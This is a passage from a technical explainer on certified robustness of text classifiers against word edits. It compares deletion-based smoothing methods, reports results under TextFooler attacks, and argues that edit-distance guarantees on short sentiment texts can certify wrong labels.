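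Guarantees can be much larger for other tasks with texts of the same length. On emails averaging 228 words, a spam detector with the same deletion rate of 90% was 97.8% accurate and had a median radius of 6, the maximum at this rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more sensitive to single words such as "not", while evidence of spam or fake news is usually spread across the text.

They also attacked the smoothed classifier directly, using TextFooler on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 54.0%, while the undefended RoBERTa's fell from 94.8% to 8.0%. TextFooler typically changes far more than two words of a long review, so the proof doesn't guarantee most of this protection. The smoothed version scored 78.6% on altered reviews that had fooled the undefended network. That is about 25 points higher than under direct attack, which suggests that the similar tests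 of Text-CRS also overstate the protection from smoothing.

The 54.0% may be too high, because Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it took more than ten minutes. Voting slows every query, so an attacker who allowed more time could succeed more often. None of their attacks only reordered or only deleted words.

Smoothing with 90% deletion reduced accuracy by about 6 points on the shortest quarter of IMDB reviews, which average 92 words, but by only about 2 points on the longest quarter, which average 461. *AdaptDel* addresses this difference by varying the deletion rate with the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because inserting or deleting a word now changes the deletion rate as well as the text. The proof has to compare two deletion rates and allow for the worst classifier consistent with the observed votes.

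*AdaptDel* reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Most of that growth comes from the size of the vocabulary. With about 50,000 possible words and more than 200 places to put them, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly ten million, or seven orders of magnitude. If *AdaptDel* counts texts the same way CERT-ED does, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to about four more edited words.

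### Guarantees that amount to mistakes

For short reviews, an edit-distance guarantee can prove that a classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "The acting is good, not bad" positive with a certified radius of 2. Two replacements turn the sentence into "The acting is bad, not good", and two deletions turn it into "The acting is bad". The certificate guarantees that the classifier also labels both of these negative sentences positive. A radius of 1 on "The acting is good" would have the same problem, because it covers replacing "good" with "bad".

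Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning and that sentiment may depend on one adjective. High certified accuracy on single sentences would therefore be evidence of undersensitivity, where a classifier keeps its prediction even though the sentiment has changed. A guarantee for two words is much safer on long reviews, since two edits seldom reverse the verdict.

Guarantees for substitution avoid this problem only if the synonym lists are good. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from GloVe embeddings, so the lists can include antonyms, and the largest had 250 candidates per word. If "bad" were the tenth candidate for "good", the radius of 16 ranks in the earlier example would cover that replacement. A better certificate for sentiment would cover only changes that preserve the label, such as substituting synonyms that people have checked or moving whole clauses.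 It would cover fewer texts, but the correct label would be the same for all of them.
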